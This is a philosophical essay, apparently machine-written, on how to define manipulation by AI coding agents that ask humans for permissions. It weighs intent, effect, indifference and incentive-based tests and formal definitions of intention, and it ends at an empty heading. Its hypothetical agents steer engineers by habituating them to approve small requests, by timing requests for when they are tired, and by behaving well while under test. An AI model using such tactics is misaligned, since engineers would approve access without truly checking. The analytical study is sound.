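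Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, makes a related objection to Tarsney's definition of deception, arguing that behavioural definitions fail to capture what people mean by strategic deception and also include simpler, less dangerous forms. A bug that marks skipped tests as passed could mislead a principal as badly as a scheming agent could, and for the deployment in question the two are equally dangerous. But fixing the bug ends the problem, while a scheming agent may try something else. The effect test is therefore better for judging a particular request than for predicting what the agent will do later.

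### When the principal is tired

An honest agent may fail the effect test because its principal was careless, but it wouldn't fail the intent test for that reason. Suppose a principal approves a request at the end of a long day without looking at the log, but would have refused it if well rested. Judged by its actual effect, the request was manipulative, even though the agent only asked.

Judging requests by their likely effects keeps a single bad evening from deciding the result, but it doesn't help when a company's engineers are always exhausted. In that case, the test has to separate the effect of the requests from the effect of tiredness. In the original example, the company could send one plain request, with the neutral summary attached, to engineers as tired as those who received the series. If 56% of them approve, compared with 50% of rested engineers, tiredness accounts for 6 of the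 10 points of distortion and the series for the other 4. The agent's developers can address the 4 points caused by the series, and the 6 caused by tiredness are a reason to give engineers fewer prompts or more time.

If an agent times its request to exploit the tiredness, the timing is part of its influence, so the fair comparison is with a request that arrives at a random time of day. The company also has reason to care about all 10 points, because a bad deployment does the same damage whoever is at fault.

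### What counts as a clear head

The effect test depends on what a principal would decide when thinking clearly, so its defenders have to define clear thinking. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions are a practical answer, but he doesn't say how much time is adequate for a given decision. It also isn't obvious what counts as a neutral summary, since the example of the operation suggests that equivalent descriptions can lead to different choices. An agent could report that 18 of 20 rehearsals passed or that 2 of 20 failed. If 55% of engineers approved after reading one version and 45% after reading the other, the distortion in the original example could be anywhere from 5 to 15 points.

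People can also have poor judgment when they are rested and well informed. Werner points out that a standard based purely on the recipient's own norms misses manipulators who exploit existing vulnerabilities, such as submissiveness. An engineer who always defers to software might approve every request even with a full day to study the log. If an agent exploited her deference, her approvals would still match her own considered decisions, so the test would detect no distortion.

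Hanna's objective standard could deal with her case, but Werner thinks it has other problems. It implies that someone can manipulate another person by moving them towards a view that both sincerely consider ideal, perhaps even after serious reflection. Noggle also doubts that there is an objective standard for every emotion. It is easier to apply an objective standard to permission requests than to emotions. Two failed rehearsals count against a deployment whatever anyone feels about them, although the company still decides how much risk to accept.

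A company could therefore tell several competent engineers how much risk it will accept, have them study the record separately, and use their decisions as the benchmark. The deferential engineer's approvals would then stand out. But an engineer who had good reasons to disagree with her colleagues would stand out too, so using this benchmark means giving up some of the respect for the principal's own judgment that Tarsney wanted to protect.

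## Tests between the two: recklessness, indifference and training incentives

The intent test catches agent B, whose plan failed, but not agent C, which had no plan. The effect test, applied to actual results, does the reverse. Several philosophers think manipulation requires more than a bad result but less than a plan to mislead. They look at how the influencer tries to get what it wants, and especially at what it doesn't care about.

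### Wanting a yes and not caring how

In a 2003 paper, Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess in Aristotle's sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, manipulative people go too far in trying to influence others, whether in how they do it, to whom or for what ends. The opposite vice is holding back when someone needs advice or needs stopping, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. A coding agent could go wrong either way, by pressing for access it doesn't need or by seeing that a deployment will fail and not asking for the permission it needs to fix the fault. But excess can't be the whole definition, because someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has made clear they don't want to hear them is also going too far, and this doesn't seem to be manipulation.

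In *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014), Baron writes that "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough for manipulation. (*Mens rea* is the legal term for the state of mind that makes an act a crime.) The manipulator aims to get the other person to do something, though they may not be aware of that aim, and is reckless about how they achieve it.

An agent that asks for permission presumably wants a yes, so whether its request passes Baron's test depends almost entirely on whether it was reckless. Suppose an agent finishes a build at six in the evening. It knows that its principal approves almost everything after six, and it asks for production access at once because that is the next step. The agent didn't choose the hour to exploit the principal's tiredness, so it passes the intent test. It probably fails Baron's test, because it knew the principal was unlikely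 to weigh the evidence but asked anyway when it could have waited until morning.

Agent B's conduct was worse than reckless, because its plan depended on the principal not checking. Agent C is harder to classify. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and agent C may not understand its principal's habits. If it doesn't, it is at most negligent, meaning that it overlooked a risk it should have noticed, and it isn't clear what a coding agent should notice. Baron's description fits agent C's developers better, if they knew that people often approve prompts without reading them and rewarded approvals anyway.

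Kate Manne loosens the requirement further in *Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive* (2014). Her example is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks don't pay her enough attention. In Manne's story, it is plausible both that the presents are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty and that Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Manne later adds that "people can even behave manipulatively despite consciously intending not to".

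A coding agent could behave like Joan. It might do unrequested favours, such as tidying documentation, mainly for engineers who have recently refused it something, and then ask again. Its choice of whom to help would be suspicious even if its instructions forbade it to pressure anyone and it was following them as it understood them.

People who think manipulation requires conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulating anyone. Another possible reply is that Joan does intend to make her relatives feel guilty but hides this from herself. On that reading, intentions can be unconscious, and the intent test can be kept if aims are understood more broadly. The broader test would cover the agent that does favours, because its behaviour changes with what it needs from each person. It doesn't clearly cover agent C, which starts small with every principal because training made this its habit.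 The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions people for whom manipulativeness has become a habit or part of their personality, and calls it counterintuitive to say that people with certain personality disorders can't act manipulatively. Agent C is a little like them, but their habits presumably grew out of things they wanted, while agent C's grew out of what its developers chose to reward.

### Indifference to reasons

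In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Michael Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence aimed at a goal, where the chosen means "are not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target". Applied to permissions, this definition gives the indifference test, which doesn't depend on finding a hidden motive. Under this test, a request is manipulative if it was shaped by what wins approval, with no regard to whether it shows the principal good reasons.

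Noggle's manipulator tries to lead someone astray, while Klenk's doesn't care where they end up as long as the influence works. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares this with Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. Liars want people to believe something false, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, also by Klenk, argues that accounts like Noggle's mistake a side effect of manipulation for its aim. A fraudster wants money and would presumably be just as happy to get it without deceiving anyone. Defenders of the intent test can answer that people intend their means as well as their ends. Agent A may have wanted only production access, but it still intended its principal to approve out of habit.

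Someone can be indifferent in this sense and still take great care. Klenk used to call it "carelessness", but found that the word made people think of laziness. Iago plans every step and pays close attention to what Othello will believe, but he doesn't care whether Othello has good reason to believe it. Similarly, agent A chose the order of its requests carefully, but not to inform its principal about the deployment.

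The indifference test is stricter than the intent test in one respect. Klenk thinks that Gorin's politician, who uses good arguments only because they win votes, is still acting manipulatively. An agent that gives sound evidence only because it works on this principal would therefore fail the indifference test, although it passes the intent test. This seems harsh for a single decision, since the principal learned what they needed to know. It makes more sense if the agent will also work for other people, because it will talk about deadlines instead when a principal responds better to them.

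### How the test reaches a machine

Klenk wants the test to apply to software without assuming that software has intentions. The argument goes roughly as follows, with agent C as the example.

1. Manipulation is not accidental. If a request happens to arrive when the principal is distracted, that alone doesn't make it manipulative.
2. An influence can be non-accidental because it has a function, even if nobody intended it. Klenk's example is a subscription that is hard to cancel. The obstacles are there because they keep customers paying, and this explains the design whether or not any particular person planned it. Agent C starts with small requests because, in training, starting small earned more approvals.
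3. The next step is to find out what explains the choice of means. YouTube's "watch next" system offers a video because the video is likely to hold the viewer's attention. Whether the viewer has any reason to watch it plays no part. In the same way, agent C's reward depended on whether people approved, and not on whether the requests had shown them good reasons.
4. Agent C's series of requests therefore has the function of influencing its principal, and revealing reasons doesn't explain its shape. By the indifference test, it is manipulative.

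The second step is the most controversial because a behaviour may have a different function from the one its designers had in mind. For example, Cursor wanted its coding model, Composer, to ask clarifying questions when a task was unclear, but extra questions became common because they spared the model a penalty for bad code. The extra questions were an accident if the developers' purpose determines the function, but not if the function depends on why training kept the behaviour. Klenk needs the second reading for cases like agent C, since nobody designed its pattern of requests.

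Agent B also fails the indifference test. It chose its sequence because the sequence would make agreeing habitual, and that was still its reason even though the principal decided to read the log. So both of the agents on which the intent and effect tests disagree fail the indifference test. The test also shares an advantage of the intent test, because it doesn't count an honest agent as manipulative merely because a tired principal didn't read.

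### Manipulative requests and manipulated principals

B's principal made a sound decision, so it would be odd to say that B manipulated them. In the 2022 chapter, Klenk separates behaving manipulatively from being manipulated, and gives a different account of being manipulated. On this account, a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. By injustice, Klenk means the violation of a right or entitlement, which can be quite minor.

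Othello illustrates the account. Othello comes to believe that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful because Iago violates Othello's entitlement to the truth. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, it would have been tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him. If Desdemona had been unfaithful, his belief would have been true but would still have resulted from manipulation. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello could make the same complaint. Klenk concludes that technology can leave people manipulated whether or not it has intentions of its own.

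On this account, agent B's request was manipulative but its principal wasn't manipulated. An engineer who approves a plain, honest request because she is exhausted has made a mistake, but no one has manipulated her unless the exhaustion is itself an injustice. Agent C's principal was manipulated if the series of requests denied them something they were entitled to, such as a fair chance to notice that the last request was different from the others. Whether principals are entitled to this is debatable, but a company could settle it for its own staff by requiring every request for production access to list the failed rehearsals and state how the new permission differs from the old ones.

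### Stretching the word or replacing it

Other philosophers agree that something has gone wrong in cases like agent C's but disagree about what to call it. In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation so that it makes better sense of machines.

Dropping intention altogether would make the concept of manipulation too broad. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp and colleagues describe Daniel, who feels a sudden desire, set off by another person, to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues hope to develop an "intention-free view" that covers algorithms without also covering Daniel's case. Klenk's requirement of a function might do this, provided that the other person's behavior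 wasn't due to its effect on Daniel. Similarly, a routine line in an agent's log about last year's outage may alarm an engineer who had to deal with it. The alarm is accidental if the line is there because every log lists past outages, but not if training kept such lines because alarmed engineers approve more requests.

Sven Nyholm's phrase "manipulation-like" is more conservative. It reserves "manipulation" for those who have the required intentions and gives systems like agent C a separate but related term. The choice of term matters little if a company would retrain agent C either way. It could matter more if a contract or rule prohibited "manipulation" and somebody argued that manipulation-like influence was therefore allowed.

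Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will draw a clear line. In a 2025 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster concept. Influences resemble the clearest cases of manipulation to a greater or lesser degree, and no set of features is both necessary and sufficient. What holds the cluster together is a metaphor, that of operating a person like a mechanism. Applied to agents B and C, Cohen's features give a mixed result:

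| Feature | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to operate the person like a mechanism | Yes | No |
| Getting into the person's head | Tried to | Yes, by building a habit |
| Exploiting a psychological vulnerability | Tried to | Yes |
| Lack of transparency | Yes, it hid its plan | Partly, since it had no plan to hide |
| Unwanted effects on the person | None | A deployment approved without good grounds |
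| Departure from what people would expect | Small, since asking in steps is normal | Small, for the same reason |

Agents B and C are both in the middle, for different reasons. Agent A has most of the features and agent D has almost none. This describes the disagreement about B and C well, but a company can't use it to decide whether to block either of them until someone decides how much each feature counts. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. One of his examples of manipulation is calming someone's insecurities by nonrational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly. On this view, an agent that begins a fifth request with a friendly apology may be manipulating its principal slightly and harmlessly.

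Anne Barnhill argues that, for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and deciding whether influence of that kind is objectionable. Here, the complaints are that agent B can't be trusted and that the approvals agent C receives don't show that anyone checked. A company can act on both complaints without deciding which agent to call manipulative.

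### Incentives

AI researchers have approached the same problem through training. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how far AI systems might manipulate people without their designers intending it. They find that definitions of manipulation vary along four axes, which are incentives, intent, covertness and harm. For a permission request, these correspond to whether influencing the principal would earn the agent more reward, whether the agent is trying to influence the principal, whether the principal can see the influence, and whether it leaves the principal worse off.

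In the abstract of the paper's first version, from March 2023, Carroll and colleagues also proposed defining a system as manipulative if it behaves "as if" it were deliberately and secretly following an incentive to alter a person or another agent. The October 2023 revision omits this definition from its abstract, although the summary on the preprint site still includes it. Without the definition, readers have the four axes but no rule for combining them.

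The phrase "as if" lets an investigator apply the definition without deciding whether the system really has intentions. The definition doesn't require harm, so agent B could qualify even though its principal came to none. An agent that openly asks every hour wouldn't qualify, because its requests aren't covert. The definition is harder to apply to agents A to D, which all sent the same messages. Judging by those messages alone, if agent C acted as if it were pursuing an incentive to change its principal, so did agent D. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to see how each agent behaves in other situations, such as when its rehearsals have failed or when its principal reads everything.

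Incentives are easier to describe exactly. An agent has a control incentive over a person's state of mind if there is a path of this kind:

agent's action → person's state → agent's reward

In agent C's training, the early requests made people more willing to agree, and their agreement produced the reward. If the agent gets one point for each approval, then at the approval rates from the earlier example, a request earns an average of 0.5 points with the neutral summary and 0.6 after the series. The extra 0.1 comes from distortion, but it counts the same as a gain from earned trust, so training will favour the series over the summary.

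Carroll and colleagues hold that an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. It isn't sufficient because the path from action to reward also runs through the person's state when an agent persuades honestly. For example, showing an engineer 20 successful rehearsals changes her beliefs, which leads her to approve the request. An agent may also never discover the manipulative route. If its developers reward each request separately, without crediting the small early requests for the large approval that comes later, the agent may never learn that starting small increases its reward. Other parts of the reward, such as a heavy penalty for failed deployments, can also outweigh the gain from manipulation.

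A training incentive isn't necessary for manipulation either. A model trained to imitate human writing is trained on many examples of nagging, flattery and false urgency, and it may reproduce them in a permission request even if it was never rewarded for getting approval. A person can also instruct an agent to pressure its principal until they give in. Finding no control incentive in an agent's training therefore rules out only one source of manipulation.

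Even so, developers can act on a control incentive as soon as they find one. Cursor, for example, could change Composer's reward without working out what the model was trying to do. Carroll and colleagues expect training on human approval to create such incentives in language models, though this is a prediction, not an experimental result. They also conclude that, without an agreed definition of manipulation or reliable ways to measure it, nobody can rule out that AI systems will learn to manipulate without their designers intending it, and that precautions are warranted. How an incentive relates to an intention depends on what it means for a machine to intend something.

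### Is indifference easier to establish than intent?

Indifference is probably easier to show than intent in agent C's case. Showing that agent C had a plan would require evidence of what went on inside the model, but an investigation into whether its training was indifferent to reasons can start with the developers' records of what earned a reward. If nothing in the reward depended on whether the principal saw good evidence, that is a strong sign of indifference, though not proof. The developers may also have trained the model for honesty or instructed it to report failures, and either could explain how it words its requests.

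Klenk suggests comparing the method an influencer chose with the one it would have chosen if its purpose had been to reveal reasons. A developer could make a similar comparison by changing the evidence available to an agent. Suppose an agent works on 100 projects where the rehearsals passed and 100 where they failed. If it asks for production access 90 times in the first group and 88 times in the second, with much the same wording, the evidence has very little effect on its requests. If it asks 90 times in the first group and 12 times in the second, the evidence has a large effect.

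But an agent like Gorin's politician would also do well in this comparison if its principals cared about evidence. The developer would also have to vary the principals and check whether the agent still reports failed rehearsals to people who never read the reports. An agent that reports them only to careful readers does so because it works on those readers. Testing an agent like B, which has a plan of its own, in this way is nearly as hard as looking for the intention directly, because an agent that knows about the comparison could behave well until it ends.

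### Does the test condemn every agent trained on approval?

Agent D's developers may have used the same reward as agent C's. If behaviour is manipulative whenever training keeps it because it wins approval, then agent D's careful, well-documented request is manipulative, and so is every polite request to install a package. Klenk says a key challenge for the view is to avoid classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly.

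One way to avoid this problem is to ask whose approval the agent learned from. Suppose that the people who supply the reward approve 90% of well-supported requests and 85% of unsupported ones. The agent gains very little by showing them good evidence, so good evidence can't explain much about how it learned to ask. If they instead approve only 20% of unsupported requests, training will favour requests because they show good evidence. Revealing reasons is then part of the explanation for the agent's behaviour, even though only approval earned a reward.

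This makes indifference a matter of degree, which is hard to reconcile with Klenk's claim that manipulators are "completely indifferent" to how they reach their goal. Taken literally, that claim would mean an agent wasn't manipulative if its reward included even a very small bonus for honesty. Klenk also asks whether revealing reasons plays a decisive role in the choice of means, which is a better standard for permission requests. Reasons are decisive if the agent would have asked differently, or not at all, had the evidence been worse. Agent D could meet that standard if failed rehearsals would have stopped it from asking, but Agent C couldn't, because it would have sent the same series whatever was in the log.

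## Whether an AI agent can have intentions, and how to define them

An AI agent's request can fail the intent test only if the agent can have aims. If AI agents can't have aims, agents A and B pass the test, just as agent D does. Philosophers disagree about whether language models can have aims. Some computer scientists have set that question aside and defined intention precisely enough to calculate whether an agent intended a particular result.

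### The dispute about machine minds

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if people can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He called this way of predicting the "intentional stance". Someone playing against a chess program does best to assume that it wants to win, whatever is going on inside it. On this view, agent A intended to build a habit if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it did, for example when a new engineer takes over and the agent has to start again.

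Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether this approach works for beliefs. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. Each model answered 16 differently worded questions about every case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer a single number for the strength of the model's belief, then used that number to predict the other answers. The predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

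These results cover only beliefs about questions with two possible answers, and to intend something, an agent must also want it. But agent A could hardly have planned its series of requests without believing that small approvals lead to larger ones, so the results remove one reason to doubt that it had a plan. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs change as it reasons, so it sometimes makes more sense to attribute a belief to one running copy than to the model in general. One session of a coding agent might likewise intend to win over a particular engineer when other sessions do not.

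*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both. These agents keep their goals and plans as written text and use a language model to act on them. Some theories, for example, treat a belief as a disposition to think and behave in certain ways, and language agents can have such dispositions. Psychofunctionalists, who look for an internal organisation like that of the human mind, may not agree.

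*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues, by contrast, that a model's words have no meaning because meaning requires intentions that models can't have. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a very undemanding kind of intention might be enough, and see no clear argument that models lack it. The paper replies that speakers often also need specific intentions to settle which person or thing an ambiguous word refers to. Even if the paper is right, an agent might influence people without meaning anything by its words, much as Skinner's students steered him just by choosing when to pay attention. The paper's further claim that models can't store semantic information is a bigger problem for the intent test, since an agent with no information about its principal couldn't plan around the principal's habits.

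*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It considers Grindrod's argument that a model's words are about things in the world because the model produces them using a link between its internal states and those things. The objection is that a model could use such a link without intending to. A log entry reading "rehearsal failed" can be about a rehearsal even though the logging software has no aims.

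### Role play

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) cites the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's warning against using words like "believes", "knows" and "intends" for AI systems. Shanahan has also suggested treating a chatbot's behaviour as role play, in which the model produces what some character would say and can easily switch to another character. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often useful for language models, but notes that their beliefs are much less stable than those of people or animals. A change of context can alter these beliefs, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it.

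*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) applies this point to research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. The paper compares models to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly. The performance doesn't show what the actor wants or how they will behave offstage.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming studies similarly can't rule out more ordinary explanations. In some,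 the researchers tell a model to achieve a goal at all costs, describe an unethical way to achieve it, and report scheming when the model uses it. A model might waver just as much over a harmless choice, such as between two desserts, if it was told to recommend one and also told that the other was better.

Suppose a researcher tells a coding agent to get production access whatever it takes, and the agent begins with small requests. This is little evidence of how often agents do so without being told, but the instruction doesn't rule out that this agent had an aim. An employee who manipulates a customer on a manager's orders still intends to manipulate the customer. Similarly, an instruction can be the source of an agent's aim.

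The comparison with acting is similarly limited, because an actor who plays a swindler takes nobody's money, whereas a coding agent that plays one while connected to a company's software sends real requests to a real engineer. If the role includes choosing requests to wear down the engineer's attention, the requests are manipulative in the sense that matters to the engineer. Role play is a better objection to predicting an agent's future behaviour from its aims, since the agent may drop a role as soon as the context changes.

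The deeper disagreement is about whether an intention is just a pattern in a system's behavior or also requires a particular kind of mind. Ward and colleagues avoid part of this disagreement by defining only the intention *with which* an agent acts, meaning the results that explain its choice, which they treat as separate from intentions as mental states. Their definition is enough for the intent test, which doesn't depend on the agent's subjective experience.

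### What would have made the action pointless?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention using a causal model, the probabilities that the agent assigns to different states of the world, and a utility function. The causal model is a set of variables with equations for how they affect each other, and the utility function gives a number for how much the agent values each possible outcome. The paper assumes that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Roughly, an agent intends a result if it wouldn't have taken the action had the action made no difference to that result.

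Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate this with Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If Louis only wants Rufus dead, he would plant the bomb even if it couldn't hurt Sibella, but not if it couldn't hurt Rufus. So he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella. The rough definition fails if Louis wants both of them dead and either death would be enough reason to plant the bomb. He would then plant it even if it could hurt only one of them, whichever one that was, so he seems to intend neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of results such that Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if doing so couldn't change any of them. Here the set contains both deaths.

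Whether an agent intended a result can also depend on what it might have done instead. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was having no job, he intended both results. If it was another job that pays the same and pleases his parents, he intended only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have had the money anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner let the investigator choose which alternatives to consider, and accept that people may disagree about the choice.

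Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends a particular result if it intends to affect the relevant variable and this is the best result it thinks possible. A surgeon whose patient dies intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. Ward and colleagues show a problem with this part of the definition by imagining a recommendation system that is rewarded when a user keeps watching, which sometimes happens because the user has fallen asleep with the app on. If sleep gives the system its best result, then by this definition the system intends the user to watch while asleep, although it can't influence whether the user falls asleep.

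### Ashton's legal definition

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws mainly on English and American criminal law. An agent directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. **Free agency.** The agent could have done something else.
2. **Knowledge.** It can observe the result or infer that it has happened.
3. **Foreseeable causality.** By the agent's own estimate, the action can cause the result.
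4. **Aim.** Either the agent wants the result, or it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause it.

Under Ashton's definition, an agent can intend a result that is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is improbable still intends to kill. The result also doesn't have to happen, so the definition treats agents A and B alike.

Anything the agent has to bring about to reach its goal also counts as intended. Ashton mentions an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official. By the same reasoning, a good motive doesn't excuse an agent that makes its principal less attentive so that it can fix an outage faster.

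The second half of the fourth condition, which Ashton calls "implicit aim", is a problem for permission requests. Agent D could have sent fewer requests. If it foresaw that this would make its principal less likely to stop checking, then it implicitly aimed at a careless principal, even though it only wanted to do its work. Ashton defends the clause by saying that courts can't look inside people's heads and have to infer aims from choices. Someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires can hardly deny meaning any harm. But asking for permission has an obvious innocent purpose, which firing a gun at someone's head usually lacks. Ashton also warns that a self-driving car that always minimised the chance of harm might never leave the garage. Similarly, a coding agent that always minimised the chance of its principal becoming careless might never ask for permission.

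Criminal law also recognises *oblique* intent, where someone knows that a side effect is practically certain if they succeed. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't need the passengers to die, but he knows that they will if his plan works. Similarly, if an agent sends 50 prompts a day because its task requires them, and knows that anyone who gets that many will stop reading them, it obliquely intends that carelessness. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds this category to two earlier formal definitions and doesn't require knowledge of the agent's utility function, so its approach would be easier to apply to a company's software. But the agent with 50 prompts would then count as manipulative under the intent test, although it gains nothing from the carelessness. Baron's notion of recklessness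 fits that agent better.

### Ward and colleagues' definition

Ward and colleagues build on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work and leave oblique intent out. In their definition, an agent intended to cause a result by an action if guaranteeing that another action would also cause it would make the other action just as good for the agent. If *a* is what the agent did, *b* is an alternative and *o* is the result, the agent intended *o* when

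value of *a* ≤ value of *b*, with *o* fixed as *a* would have made it.

For example, Alice waters her plants, but she would be just as happy not to if they were going to grow anyway. She therefore intends them to grow.

Side effects don't meet this condition. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Getting the insurance money meets the condition, because he wouldn't want to start the fire if the money were going to arrive anyway. Intermediate steps also meet it. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and to use the espresso machine, because it could skip either step if someone else had already done it.

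An agent may also need several reasons before it acts. Ward and colleagues describe Alice giving to charity because she wants to help people, look generous and get a tax deduction, though none of these benefits alone would be worth the money. Guaranteeing only the tax deduction wouldn't stop her from giving, so the simple version implies that she didn't intend to get it. The refined version counts a result as intended if it belongs to a minimal set of results that together satisfy the inequality, meaning that no smaller set within it is enough. If the set didn't have to be minimal, the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives but doesn't care about, could be added to it and count as intended.

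The last refinement excludes results that happen by chance. Suppose a spy sends signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield. If a submarine misses the signal and wanders into the minefield at random, the spy didn't intentionally cause this, even though the spy wanted it to happen. The full definition therefore uses a minimal set of circumstances as well as a minimal set of results. In each of these circumstances, the agent's choice must have caused the result according to the agent's own understanding of the world, so an agent can't intend something it believes it can't affect. For example, an agent that asks for access on a Friday evening didn't intend its principal to be tired, but it may have intended the principal to decide without reading the log.

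### A worked example

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to make a small permission request that its principal is sure to approve. Making the request takes time, which loses the agent 1 unit of value. The approval helps make agreeing a habit, and the habit raises the chance of a later, larger permission from 0.4 to 0.7.

One agent, the planner, values the later permission at 10 and gets nothing else from the small request. Asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to it, and not asking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it asks. If the principal were going to have the habit anyway, not asking would be worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is at least as good as asking, so the planner intended to create the habit.

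An honest agent needs the small permission for a task worth 3 and puts no value on the later one. A third agent has both motives. The table gives the value of each option to each agent.

| Agent | Asking | Not asking | Not asking, habit guaranteed | Not asking, task guaranteed | Not asking, both guaranteed | What it intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 | The habit |
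| Honest agent | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Finishing the task |
| Agent with both motives | 9 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 10 | Both |

The honest agent also creates the habit, since it sends the same request to the same kind of principal. But guaranteeing the habit gives it no reason to stop asking, so the habit is a side effect. The agent with both motives would still ask if either result alone were guaranteed, because 7 is less than 9. It would stop if both were guaranteed, because 10 is more than 9. So it intended both results, including the habit, even though it also had an honest reason to ask.

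The choice of alternative matters here too. Suppose the agent with both motives could have got the small permission by filling in a form, with the same loss of 1 but without showing its principal a prompt. The form is worth 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. If the habit were guaranteed, the form would be worth 9, as much as asking. So, compared with using the form, the agent intended only to create the habit. A company that suspects mixed motives could look for cases where an agent prompted its principal although it could have got the same permission without a prompt.

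The table uses the simpler version of the definition, which leaves out chance. To see how the full version works, suppose the later request is equally likely to arrive on any of ten kinds of day. The principal would agree anyway on four of them, agree only out of habit on three, and refuse regardless on three. Under the full version, the planner intended the habit only for the three kinds of day on which it would change the decision, because guaranteeing the habit on the other seven would gain the agent nothing.

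### Which habit did it intend?

The "habit" in the example above covers two changes in the principal. After a run of successful small jobs, the principal has seen good work, which is a basis for trust. The principal may also have stopped checking, which gives no basis for trust. An agent that plans to earn trust and an agent that plans to exploit carelessness both intend the "habit", but only the second is manipulative by the intent test.

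Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state that intention depends on the model, and they show that splitting one variable into two can change whether an outcome counts as intended. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches five other people. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the person who diverted the trolley intended it to hit him but didn't intend him to die. If a single variable covers both, that person intended his death.

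For permission requests, the intent test itself gives a reason to split the habit, because it treats good and bad routes to approval differently. Suppose again that asking costs 1, that the later permission is worth 10, and that the series raises its chance from 0.4 to 0.7. Three planners have different beliefs about where the increase comes from:

| What the agent believes | Asking | Not asking, good work seen anyway | Not asking, checking stopped anyway | What it intended |
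|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it comes from seeing good work | 6 | 7 | 4 | To show good work |
| All of it comes from not checking | 6 | 4 | 7 | To stop the checking |
| 0.25 comes from good work and 0.05 from not checking | 6 | 6.5 | 4.5 | To show good work |

The agent in the first row is earning trust, and the one in the second is agent A. If the principal stops checking *because* the work has been good, agent A also intended to show good work, as a means of getting the checking to stop. Its work may then be as careful as the other agent's, but only agent A meant the checking to stop.

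The agent in the last row would gain a little from a careless principal, but the trust it earns is reason enough to ask. Now suppose the small request reduces the agent's payoff by only 0.2. Asking is then worth 6.8, more than the 6.5 the agent would get by not asking if its principal had already seen good work. The agent would therefore ask just to make its principal careless, and the definition now counts the carelessness as intended. This seems right, but it is awkward for software agents, which can send another prompt with very little effort. A very small advantage can therefore be enough for the definition to count a side effect as intended.

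An agent might also not distinguish between the two changes. Its model of the principal could be as simple as "more approvals now mean more approvals later". It would then intend to make approval more likely, without intending either to show good work or to stop the checking. The intent test is hard to apply to this agent, because the agent isn't aiming at a bad route to approval. Klenk's indifference test is easier to apply, since revealing reasons plays no part in how the agent chooses its requests.

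### From values to behaviour

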